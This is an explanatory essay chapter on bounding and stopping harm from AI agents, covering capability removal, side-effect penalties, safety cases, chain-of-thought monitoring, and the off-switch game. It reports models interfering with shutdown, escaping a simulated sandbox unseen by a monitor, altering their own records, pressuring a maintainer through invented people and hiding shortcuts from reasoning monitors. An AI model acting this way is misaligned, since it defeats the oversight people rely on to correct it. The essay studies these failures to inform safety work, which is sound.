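### Removing dangerous abilities

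Developers can also try to limit what a system knows how to do. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes removing an ability from suppressing it. A model that has learned to refuse questions about making pathogens usually still has the knowledge, and further training or a cleverly worded request can bring it out. To remove the knowledge, developers can leave the relevant documents out of the training data, but they have to find almost all of them. They can also try to make a trained model forget, but researchers have repeatedly found traces of the material afterward.

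Even complete removal may not last, because a model might work out the missing knowledge from harmless facts it still has. Much dangerous knowledge is also useful; people need virology to make vaccines, for example. And a model may still have an ability that doesn't appear in a test. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that making an ability harder to recover still stops most people who would misuse it. That is a good reason to make recovery harder, but it doesn't provide a bound on the harm that remains possible.

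Removing abilities also does little to prevent side effects. The hospital's agent ruined the vaccines by switching off a socket, and no developer would remove the ability to switch off sockets.

For agents with access to something like a bank account, Siddiqui and colleagues put more trust in controls outside the model, some of which can give firm guarantees. One method labels every piece of information by how trustworthy its source is and tracks which pieces have influenced the agent. The hospital could then block payments as soon as the agent has read an email from an unknown supplier. This works whatever the email contains, if the labels are right. Tracking this influence can take more computation than running the model.

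### Conditions in which the system is predictable

An operator may be able to use an unreliable system safely by running it only where it works. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, which all average 62.5 per cent across roads that vary in fog and number of bends. One system's score depends almost entirely on the bends, so a simple formula predicts where it will do well. The scores of two others follow no simple pattern.

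For simplicity, suppose that the first system always arrives safely on roads with fewer than ten bends and never on other roads, and that 62.5 per cent of trips are on the straighter roads. Its operator can allow only those trips and have no accidents. If another system fails on the same share of trips but at random, its operator must either accept an accident on 37.5 per cent of trips or refuse every trip.

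This approach only requires predicting whether a trip will end safely, not every turn of the steering wheel. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that fully verifying general-purpose systems is no longer feasible and may not always be necessary.

Restricting a system to predictable conditions reduces accidents, but it doesn't give a limit that holds whatever the system does, because the operator has to measure the right conditions and stay within them. Conditions can change during use, as when fog comes down halfway through a trip. The condition that matters may also be one that nobody thought to record, as with the classifier that recognised snow instead of wolves. If an agent behaves differently when it thinks nobody is testing it, its belief is such a condition, and the operator can't check it as they would the weather.

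### Penalties for side effects

A designer can't list everything that the robot in the vase example might break. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty that needs no list, which they called attainable utility preservation. It relies on the idea that damage usually changes what one can do afterwards. The designers give the agent some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalise any action that changes how well the agent could achieve them:

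$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. $Q_i(s,a)$ is how much of auxiliary goal $i$ the agent could still achieve after the action. The designers choose $\lambda$, which sets the strength of the penalty.

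Suppose the hospital's agent has two auxiliary goals and could achieve 10 points of each if it did nothing. Switching off a corridor light earns a reward of 0.10 and lowers one of these values to 9.8. Switching off the freezer earns 0.15, but a week later the vaccines are warm, and one of the values has fallen to 4. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the setting that Turner and his co-authors used, the rewards become

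$$\text{light: } 0.10 - 0.67 \times \tfrac{0.2}{20} \approx 0.09, \qquad \text{freezer: } 0.15 - 0.67 \times \tfrac{6}{20} \approx -0.05.$$

The agent switches off the light and leaves the freezer on, although nobody mentioned vaccines. If neither auxiliary goal had depended on the freezer's contents, the agent would have faced no penalty for switching the freezer off and would have done so.

The penalty applies to gains in the agent's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. In small simulated worlds, an agent without the penalty wedged a crate in a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. An agent with the full version of the penalty did none of these, even though its auxiliary goals were chosen at random.

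A simpler version, which looked only one step ahead, still disabled the switch. Shutdown was two steps away, so the agent seemed to lose hardly anything by doing nothing for one step. In the example Turner and colleagues work through, the penalty is 1, but a comparison with actual shutdown would have given 250 at their usual settings. The freezer poses the same problem. A minute after the agent cuts the power, the vaccines are still cold and the agent could restore the supply, so it has lost almost nothing. The calculation above therefore compares the hospital's state a week later.

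If the penalty is too strong, the agent stops working at all. In these small worlds, reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. That made the fraction in the formula 1, so the reward of 1 for finishing became $1 - \lambda$, which is negative when $\lambda$ is above 1. With $\lambda$ that high, the agent never finished.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in a much larger game, where patterns of cells grow and die on their own. The agent had to build or remove certain patterns, and it caused a side effect when it disturbed other patterns that didn't affect its reward. This time the agent had only one auxiliary goal, which it derived from random exploration.

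| Task | Side effects, as a share of an ordinary agent's | Reward compared with an ordinary agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few others nearby | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, many others nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

These reductions are useful, but Turner and colleagues measured them on the same levels the agents had trained on. The agents could still do serious damage during training.

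*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for agents built on language models. Some of the favours these agents did for each other harmed an absent team. A penalty that named this harm reduced its rate from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent among favours designed as traps. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the success rate of the agents requesting them fell by the same amount.

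A penalty of this kind sets no upper limit on harm, because an agent will accept any side effect for a large enough reward. The agent in the example would switch off the freezer if doing so earned 0.25 instead of 0.15. Overman and Bayati (2026) add in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the original method offers no principled way to choose $\lambda$ and no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their own method adjusts the strength of the penalty as mistakes are discovered, which limits the long-run rate of bad outcomes but not the damage from any one of them.

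### Bounds on probability

When nobody can rule a harm out, it may still be possible to show that it is unlikely. If the harm can happen only through certain causes, its probability is at most the sum of theirs:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n.$$

The probability of harm is at most the sum of the probabilities of its possible causes. This is true even if the causes are related, but somebody has to be sure that the list of causes is complete. If the harm requires two safeguards to fail, its probability is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has*. If two safeguards each fail one time in a hundred and fail independently, the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000. If an agent that gets past the first can get past the second with the same trick, the probability is 1 in 100.

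In 2024 a group led by David Dalrymple proposed a research programme called guaranteed safe AI, which would combine a model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification, either with certainty or with a known probability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists both this and attempts to turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code that a computer can verify as research areas. Such a translation would not work for everything, since even a physicist who can write down the algorithm for steering a rocket cannot write down the one she uses to recognise her mother.

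One criticism is that nobody can write a good enough model of the world, and the *Singapore Consensus* itself calls such models "challenging to construct". *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) makes a more theoretical criticism. It argues that no finite verifier can certify every safe system if systems can be arbitrarily complex. As with the checkable lists of programs, this does not stop people who need only a few safe systems and can choose ones that the verifier can handle. Later work has often aimed for less than the original programme. *Containment Verification* needs a model of the agent's boundary instead of the whole world, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, has since worked on a guarantee about training.

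### An honest predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes using one AI system to check the outputs of others, which is safe only if the checker is trustworthy. The checker is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, such as "the vaccines will be unusable next week if the agent switches off socket 14". Its training data separate the fact that someone made a claim from whether the claim is true, which is meant to stop it from merely imitating what people say. The developers never reward it for what happens after people use its answers, so training does not encourage it to steer events.

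A separate guardrail program uses these estimates to decide what to release. For a harmful event $H$ that the designers have named, it compares the log-odds of $H$ if an answer goes out with the log-odds if it does not:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{withhold}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The guardrail withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$. It can also block an agent's proposed action on the same basis and use a safe default instead. The rule is strictest when the initial risk is small. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, for example, the guardrail blocks an action that raises the risk from 1 to 2 in 10,000, because $\Delta$ is about 0.69. It allows an action that raises the risk from 10 to 11 per cent, where $\Delta$ is about 0.11, although that action adds a hundred times as much risk.

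The main theorem is about the predictor and not about any particular action. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$, over the whole period of use, by more than a limit that the designers have set. Bengio and colleagues group predictors by how well they score on the training objective. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ the most by which training can multiply that share. Then at every stage of training

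$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each group, and training multiplies this by no more than 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines because the assumptions already contain most of the result. Neither $C$ nor $R$ can be calculated directly. Bengio and colleagues expect both to be small, since a predictor would have to make many coordinated mistakes to cause $H$ and training doesn't reward it for doing so.

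They describe a chatbot that gradually harms the mental health of 100 users, which might require the predictor to miss the danger 100 times for each user. If each miss had an independent probability of 1 per cent, the probability of all 10,000 misses would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The illustration is misleading if the misses share a cause. A predictor with one false belief, for instance that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, might make all 10,000 mistakes together, with a probability that could be closer to 1 per cent.

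The guarantee also depends on the evidence in the training data. An honest predictor trained on everything chemists knew in 1930 would have rated CFCs as safe.

Bengio and colleagues do not settle how to define the harmful event. If the hospital defines $H$ as the death of a patient this week, the guardrail may let the vaccines spoil. If it defines $H$ as any damage to anything, the guardrail will block nearly every action. They write that a definition without loopholes that a system could find would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They hope a weaker definition will be enough, because it affects only the guardrail and training never rewards the predictor for exploiting its loopholes. They also want the predictor to consider several readings of the definition and be cautious about all of them. This may help with vague wording, but not with a harm that the designers left out.

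### Dividing up one chance in ten thousand

A safety case with a numerical target shows how much evidence it would take to bound the probability of harm. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted one for RobotCorp, an invented company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means that, over the robots' lifetime, there is any death, more than one casualty, or a loss of more than $10 million.

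The case divides this allowance equally between harms that involve human malice and harms that don't, giving 1 in 20,000 to each. It then splits the second half between mistakes and scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues a goal the company doesn't want.

| Cause of harm | Largest probability allowed | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
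| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Scheming, through the robots' code | 1 in 40,000 | An outline argument, with most of the evidence still "to be gathered" |
| Scheming, through the company's own systems | No number | Claims without evidence |

The first three rows already add up to 1 in 10,000, which leaves nothing for the fourth. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet divided the allowance for scheming. They also list two open problems. Nobody derived the target of 1 in 10,000 from anything, and they haven't tested the rule for assigning each harm to one cause on harms with mixed causes. RobotCorp would use their case to decide whether to pay for more work, not whether to start using the agent.

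Filling in the third row would be hard. The case relies mainly on reviewing the agent's code and on physical limits in the robots that no code can override. Suppose the agent does scheme and makes one attempt at sabotage, which reviewers catch with 99 per cent probability. The physical limits may then fail at most 1 time in 400, since

$$0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{400} = \tfrac{1}{40{,}000}.$$

If the agent makes 100 independent attempts, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets past the reviewers. The physical limits may fail only about 1 time in 25,000. A motor too weak to injure anyone would protect people as well after a hundred attempts as after one.

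### How harm gets past a limit

Premise 4 is that a powerful system can do more harm than any acceptable limit allows. This is false of some powerful systems, such as a brilliant agent that can control only the hospital's corridor lights and has no way to reach anything else. But that restriction would waste the agent's abilities. People want general systems that can read their email, install software and buy things, and an agent can do harm with each of these permissions. In both incidents of July 2026, agents reached outsiders through access they had for downloading software. Premise 4 is therefore more likely to be true of the systems people most want to use.

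Limiting each agent separately doesn't cap their combined effect. A thousand agents with cards like the hospital's could spend 15 million euros in 30 days. A shared account with its own cap would limit their total spending, but some combined effects don't pass through an account. If agents in 10,000 hospitals each switched off 50 kilowatts in the same second, in response to the same change in electricity price, demand would fall by 500 megawatts. That might destabilise a power grid even though no hospital had exceeded its own limit.

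Small risks can also add up within one system. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many releases, each below the guardrail's threshold, might together exceed the limit for the whole period of use. Ten actions that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4 could all pass a threshold of 0.5. If their effects add, they multiply the odds by $e^4$, or about 55, which turns a risk of 1 in 10,000 into about 1 in 180. A limit on the total risk from all actions would prevent this in principle. RobotCorp has a similar problem with an agent that splits its sabotage over several harmless-looking code changes. Barrett and colleagues propose analysing all the agent's changes together, but note that this control has no standard precedent.

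An agent may be able to persuade people to do what it can't do itself. The hospital's agent can spend only 500 euros a day, but it could email the finance office about an urgent repair costing 20,000 euros, and a busy clerk might pay, so the money would be spent even though the cap worked. *Containment Verification* excludes deception and manipulation from its guarantee because the boundary checks what type of action the agent takes, not what its messages mean. When Barrett and colleagues compared their case with official guidance on untrustworthy employees, they were surprised to find that they had not considered the agent's influence over staff. Claude Mythos 5 has already tried to pressure a software maintainer through invented people. A reliable limit must therefore also cover anyone the agent can talk to, for example by requiring the clerk to telephone the engineer before paying.

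Finally, a limit may fail to block a way of causing harm that nobody knows about. An agent confined to the hospital's lights could switch them rapidly and trigger the generator fault from the first example, which even the manufacturer had not discovered. The hospital might have thought the agent could do no worse than leave people in the dark. A superintelligence that used facts unknown to people would be an extreme case of the same problem. Limits on general quantities are less vulnerable to this than lists of forbidden acts, though nobody can be sure that they have limited every quantity that matters. For example, a relay that allowed only ten switches an hour would probably prevent the generator fault, even if the person who installed it had never heard of the fault and only wanted the bulbs to last.

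These objections show that many real limits have gaps, but they don't make Premise 2 true. To set a good limit, people need to know what the system can reach, what happens at the boundary and how much damage is possible inside it. That can be a lot to know, especially about human beings, but it is much less than a full prediction of what the system will cause.

### What limit would be acceptable?

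None of these methods determines how much risk to accept. Bengio and colleagues treat their limit as a value judgement for the designers, and RobotCorp's figure of 1 in 10,000 has no derivation. The acceptable level of risk also depends on who bears the loss. RobotCorp considered using an existing safety case in which Google DeepMind claims that its model can't cause "severe harm" by scheming. Reviewers of that case took "severe harm" to mean losses above a billion dollars. Barrett and colleagues point out that this is far more than many customers could accept.

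The number of users and the length of time matter as well. If 10,000 companies each run a 1 in 10,000 risk every three months, they should expect about one serious accident every three months between them. Society might accept that if the accident were a 10-million-dollar loss and the robots prevented many others. If the harm were human extinction, a single 1 in 10,000 risk every three months would be intolerable to most people, since over a century it would add up to about 4 per cent:

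$$1 - 0.9999^{400} \approx 0.039.$$

An AI system that isn't completely safe may still be worth using, because the alternatives aren't completely safe either. Suppose that cleaners at the hospital accidentally unplug the freezer and ruin the vaccines about once in 500 years. If an agent could switch the freezer off, but the chance of it ruining the vaccines that way had a well-supported bound of 1 in 10,000 per year, it would add at most a twentieth as much risk. If it also prevented half of the cleaners' accidents, the vaccines would be safer with it than without it. To decide whether to use the agent, the hospital needs to compare the total risks and benefits of the two arrangements.

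The comparison is harder for a catastrophe that nobody could recover from and that would also kill people who had no say in the decision. Keeping the risk of extinction below 1 in 10,000 over a century means keeping it below about 1 in 4 million in each three-month period. By the formula for a flawed safety argument, an argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong could support that figure only if the chance of extinction when the argument was wrong were below 1 in 4,000. Keeping the system away from anything that could kill on such a scale would help reduce the chance of extinction if the argument is wrong, which more calculation within the same argument would do little to change.

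## Noticing harm and stopping it in time

A harm that nobody ruled out may still do little damage if somebody stops it quickly. Premise 3 is that nobody can rely on this. Some harms leave people days to respond and others leave them no time at all, so the premise may be true of one and false of another. Counting from the moment the harm begins, people stop it in time if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{irreversible}}.$$

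Suppose the hospital's agent is tidying a shared drive and starts deleting patient records, one every second. An administrator notices after 20 minutes, takes 10 more to decide that something is wrong, and needs another 5 to cut off the agent's access. In those 35 minutes the agent deletes

$$35 \times 60 = 2{,}100 \text{ records}.$$

If the hospital copies the drive every night and keeps each copy for a month where the agent can't reach it, staff have weeks to notice the deletions and restore the records, so the deletions are only a nuisance. Without copies, each deletion is immediately irreversible. An administrator who reacted twice as fast would then save 1,050 records, whereas backups would save nearly all of them. Giving people more time to reverse harm is often easier than getting them to react faster.

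A good average response time can also be misleading. Suppose the vaccines in the freezer stay cold for six hours without power. A nurse answers the temperature alarm within half an hour 99 times in 100, but the other time nobody hears it for 12 hours. The average delay is about 37 minutes, a tenth of the time available, but the hospital still loses the vaccines in one power cut in a hundred.

OpenAI says it could now meet the condition in a case like the break-in at Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the company's report that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been enough time to stop the agents. But the system shortens only the first of the three delays, and OpenAI's staff had already received an alert in June and let the test continue.

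A monitor can check each action before the agent takes it, so that harm can be stopped before it starts. Detection can then trigger an automatic safeguard or human review, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes. An automatic safeguard is fast but will sometimes block useful work. Human review can take too much staff time because of false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor flags 9 of those 10 along with 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Staff would have to go through about 1,000 false alarms to find the 9 real ones. At five minutes each, that is more than 80 hours of work a day. To be of much use, a monitor therefore needs good evidence of which actions are harmful.

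### Reading a model's reasoning

The best evidence so far has come from the chain of thought, the text that models write while they work out what to do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this text as a rare opportunity, because people can check it for an intention to misbehave. The paper also warns that the opportunity is fragile and that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed.

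The command to delete a file looks the same whether an agent is clearing space or doing damage, but the agent's reasoning may reveal the purpose before the file is deleted. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, reported that reading a model's reasoning could catch far more cheating on programming tasks than watching its actions and outputs alone. GPT-4o successfully monitored o3-mini, even though o3-mini is the more capable model.

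This works only while models need to write their plans down and do so openly. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, predicted that these conditions would probably erode unless somebody intervened. The forecast was based partly on 25 interviews with experts, according to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. By December the institute had measurements, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring work were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

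One such property is a model's need to write out its reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Nobody knows how these times translate to planning something harmful, which is less like a competition problem and may involve waiting to see how other people respond. But a monitor that reads only written reasoning can't be relied on to catch a plan short enough for the model to work out without writing.

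AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being asked.

In another test, models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it actually made, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs, so the share of all runs that ended in an undetected escape was

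$$0.36 \times 0.45 \approx 16\%.$$

The 45 per cent figure is the relevant one for judging the monitor, while the 16 per cent figure is closer to the risk from this model when someone asks it to escape. Both come from a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated sequences of actions.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is markedly harder to monitor. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told they were being monitored. Some had tried to alter their own records or weaken the monitoring of OpenAI's internal work, but their reasoning openly disclosed these attempts. METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

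AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) explains why it might not. The better a model is at predicting text before any further training, the more it can work out without writing down its reasoning. Later training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, can make it better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI acknowledges that these two abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but both come from methods developers use to make models more capable. OpenAI therefore expects this kind of monitoring to get harder as models improve.

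### A penalty that removed the warning

Developers can also damage this evidence by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanied Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released model, where this happened. The run penalised the model for shortcuts, such as passing an automatic test without solving the problem, but by mistake the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

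Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone who counted those words would have thought the penalty was working. But features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent *more* common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with their signs, the number of silent ones grew by a factor of

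$$1.26 \times \frac{36.4}{11.2} \approx 4.1.$$

In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it to mention them less in the other run. However, that drop comes from one small run, and most shortcuts at the end of it still left a trace in the reasoning.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes accidents at Anthropic similar to Google's. It warns that researchers may miss bad behaviour, or see it and conclude from innocent-looking reasoning that it was unintentional. Later models that learn from the affected reasoning could learn to reason the same way. Redwood adds that Anthropic doesn't rely much on readable reasoning when it argues that its models are safe, so the accidents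 weakened its argument less than they would have for a company that does. OpenAI does rely on it, and calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases.

For Premise 3, this means a warning sign can fail unnoticed. Developers can easily find a broken temperature alarm by warming the sensor, but to tell whether a model's reasoning has become less honest, they need another way to detect shortcuts, as Google had when it examined the solutions themselves.

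### Would an agent let people switch it off?

After people notice a harm and decide to stop it, the agent still has to stop. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, used a model they called the off-switch game to describe conditions under which an agent would have a reason to let people switch it off.

A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the person it works for, where $U$ may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off. The robot wants what is best for the person but is unsure what $U$ is. The person knows, and lets the robot go ahead only if $U$ is positive. Then

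$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

The left side is what the robot can expect if it lets the person decide, and the right side is the best it can expect otherwise. Letting the person decide is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever $U$ could be positive or negative given what the robot knows.

Suppose the hospital's agent estimates that switching off a certain socket has a 90 per cent chance of saving 10 euros and a 10 per cent chance of costing 50. If it acts at once, the average gain is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$ euros. If it lets the engineer decide, she forbids the switch-off in the bad case, and the average gain is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ euros. The agent therefore does better by letting her decide, even without a rule that it must obey her.

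The agent has no reason to ask the engineer if it is certain. If it knows that $U$ is positive, the two sides are equal and she can't improve on its decision. Her own mistakes also weaken the reason to ask. Suppose she gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If the agent is 90 per cent confident, asking her is worth 7.6 euros, which is still more than acting alone. If it is 99 per cent confident, asking is worth about 8.9 euros and acting at once is worth 9.4, so it will act without asking her.

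This is sensible if the agent's confidence is justified, but people want an off-switch mainly for agents that are confident and wrong. Ryan Carey made this objection in 2017, showing that a robot with mistaken assumptions about what people value may ignore an instruction to shut down. The game also assumes that the agent is trying to serve the person. The robot that likes red floors is certain of its own goal, and it has a reason to resist being switched off because it could then paint no more floors.

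The game shows how someone might design an agent that accepts correction. Developers did not build today's language models this way, and only experiments can show how the models respond to being switched off.

### The shutdown experiments and what they mean

The best-known experiments date from 2025 and tested models that are now several generations old. Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, gave models a series of easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade instructed it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

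Some people took this as the beginning of a drive for self-preservation, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, but not which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added that allowing the shutdown took priority even if the problems were unfinished, the models they tested stopped interfering.

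Palisade then tried many more wordings and models. It again found that clearer instructions made a large difference, but some models still interfered with shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time despite explicit instructions not to. Models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, even though developers normally put their most important rules there. This is hard to explain as a misunderstanding, but it doesn't show that the models want to survive either. A model that training has rewarded for finishing tasks might treat a shutdown like any other obstacle.

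Of the two explanations, confusion should become less common as models get better at understanding people, while persistence might increase with training. The difference matters less to someone trying to stop an agent today. Summer Yue, for example, had no time to write an unambiguous instruction while OpenClaw was deleting her email.

She stopped it by running to the computer. A switch that asks the agent to stop is only as reliable as the agent, but a circuit breaker or a bank's cancellation of a card works even if the agent doesn't comply. The agent must not be able to change these switches, just as it must not be able to change its spending limits, and they must work on every copy of it.

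The controls for stopping an AI agent also have to be safe to use. If the agent controls the ventilation in an operating theatre, cutting it off at the wrong moment could do more harm than the fault, and the engineer will hesitate. A simple thermostat and fan controller that takes over whenever the agent stops would help her decide faster.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Societies face the same problem, with delays of years. David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher, described the difficulty in 1980. People can easily change a new technology, but they can't yet tell what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

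As a technology spreads, its harms take less time to notice, because more users produce more evidence, but more time to stop. A single clinic that uses an AI agent to schedule appointments can go back to the telephone within days. Once every clinic in the country has used one for ten years, the receptionists and paper diaries are gone, and going back could take years even if everyone agreed it was necessary.

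Collingridge wanted people to keep technologies flexible and proceed in small steps, with many people making decisions separately, so that they could learn quickly and their mistakes would do little damage. He didn't conclude that they should give up, or that they should forbid anything whose effects they could not foresee.

The economist Joshua Gans made a similar case for AI in 2024, in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*. He granted that many of its consequences would be unforeseeable, and that such consequences are often hard to reverse. His example was social media, which many people now think harms children's mental health, but which is so widespread that there is no simple regulatory remedy. Gans still thought people did not have to choose between accepting AI whole and refusing it. More than 1,000 researchers and executives had asked in 2023 for a pause of at least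 six months, but he thought a pause would delay benefits such as better cancer detection. He proposed running more small experiments instead, to find the harms while the damage could still be limited.

He also wanted continual research to spot harms as soon as they appear, and changes to institutions and infrastructure that would make it easier to withdraw AI. He did not describe these changes, but for the clinics they might mean keeping a few receptionists and having them run the appointments without the agent for one day a month. This would cost money every month and look wasteful until it was needed, so a clinic under pressure to save is likely to drop it.

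### When small trials tell us about large ones

A trial is informative about harms that appear quickly and affect each user separately. If an agent wrongly cancels 1 appointment in 200, a month-long trial in ten clinics will reveal it, and the rate in 1,000 clinics will probably be similar. Trials are much less informative about harms that take years to appear. A ten-year trial of CFCs in one town, for example, would have found no harm.

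Harms from interactions between agents grow faster than the number of agents, because $n$ agents form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Two scheduling agents, for instance, might keep reacting to each other's bookings until both diaries are full of appointments that nobody asked for. Suppose each pair has a 1 in 100,000 chance per month of getting into a harmful exchange like this. Then 100 agents would have about one such exchange every 20 months on average, and 1,000 agents would have about five a month.

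| Agents | Pairs | Harmful exchanges expected per month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.00045 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 5 |

A trial with 10 agents would almost certainly reveal no incidents, although 1,000 agents would cause about five a month. Incidents increase more than ten-thousandfold when the number of agents increases a hundredfold. But someone who doubled the number of agents every few months would probably see the first incidents somewhere between 100 and 500 agents, while there was still time to respond. This is a reason to expand in steps and to wait at each step for at least as long as the harm would take to appear.

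Expanding use in steps helps less when a harm needs a minimum number of agents, as a coordinated attack might, because the last small trial can show no sign of it. It also fails if the agent behaves well only while it has little power, which was the sound part of Marcus Arvan's argument against testing. Finally, a clerk who checks every one of the agent's bookings in the first month may check none by the third year, so a short trial tests the agent under closer supervision than it may get later.

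### Systems that can be put back

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, assumes that some unintended consequences will occur whatever people do. He gives three causes: people may not have taken enough care, the knowledge needed to foresee the outcome may not have existed, or the outcome may still have been open because it depended on events and choices still to come. He calls the third cause indeterminacy, and he thinks AI systems are especially prone to it because they adapt to their surroundings on their own.

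He thinks that designing a system around good values is necessary, but that it is a matter of taking care and so doesn't address the other two causes. He is also sceptical of building moral reasoning into the system so that it can supervise itself. Nobody fully understands human moral ability, and machinery added to control a complicated system tends to make it more complicated, with more ways to surprise people.

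He proposes instead a set of "meta-values", which govern how a system may change rather than what it should do. His candidates are reversibility, adaptability, accountability and transparency. A system should, for instance, save versions of itself as it develops so that people can restore an earlier one, and it should keep a record they can use to learn what went wrong. He wants these requirements built in so that the system can't drop them as it adapts. He leaves out harmlessness and fairness because what counts as harmful or fair depends on context and may change, while the ability to go back is useful whatever people later decide.

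For the same reason, van de Poel wants designers to let people intervene in ways nobody planned. Engineers usually try to remove such freedom. For example, a chainsaw won't run unless the user presses two switches at once, which keeps both hands away from the chain. Van de Poel agrees with this design for chainsaws, but a system that allows only planned uses also stops people from intervening in unplanned ways to prevent harm. He accepts that the extra freedom will sometimes lead to misuse.

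He admits that this doesn't guarantee full control or the absence of harm. His reversibility applies only to the system, since he considers it unrealistic to demand that everything an AI system does be reversible. If the hospital's agent gradually develops a habit of switching off freezers, the hospital can restore last month's version, but the vaccines stay ruined. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded. Meta-values therefore help most when a system goes wrong slowly and does many small harms, and do little about a single large harm.

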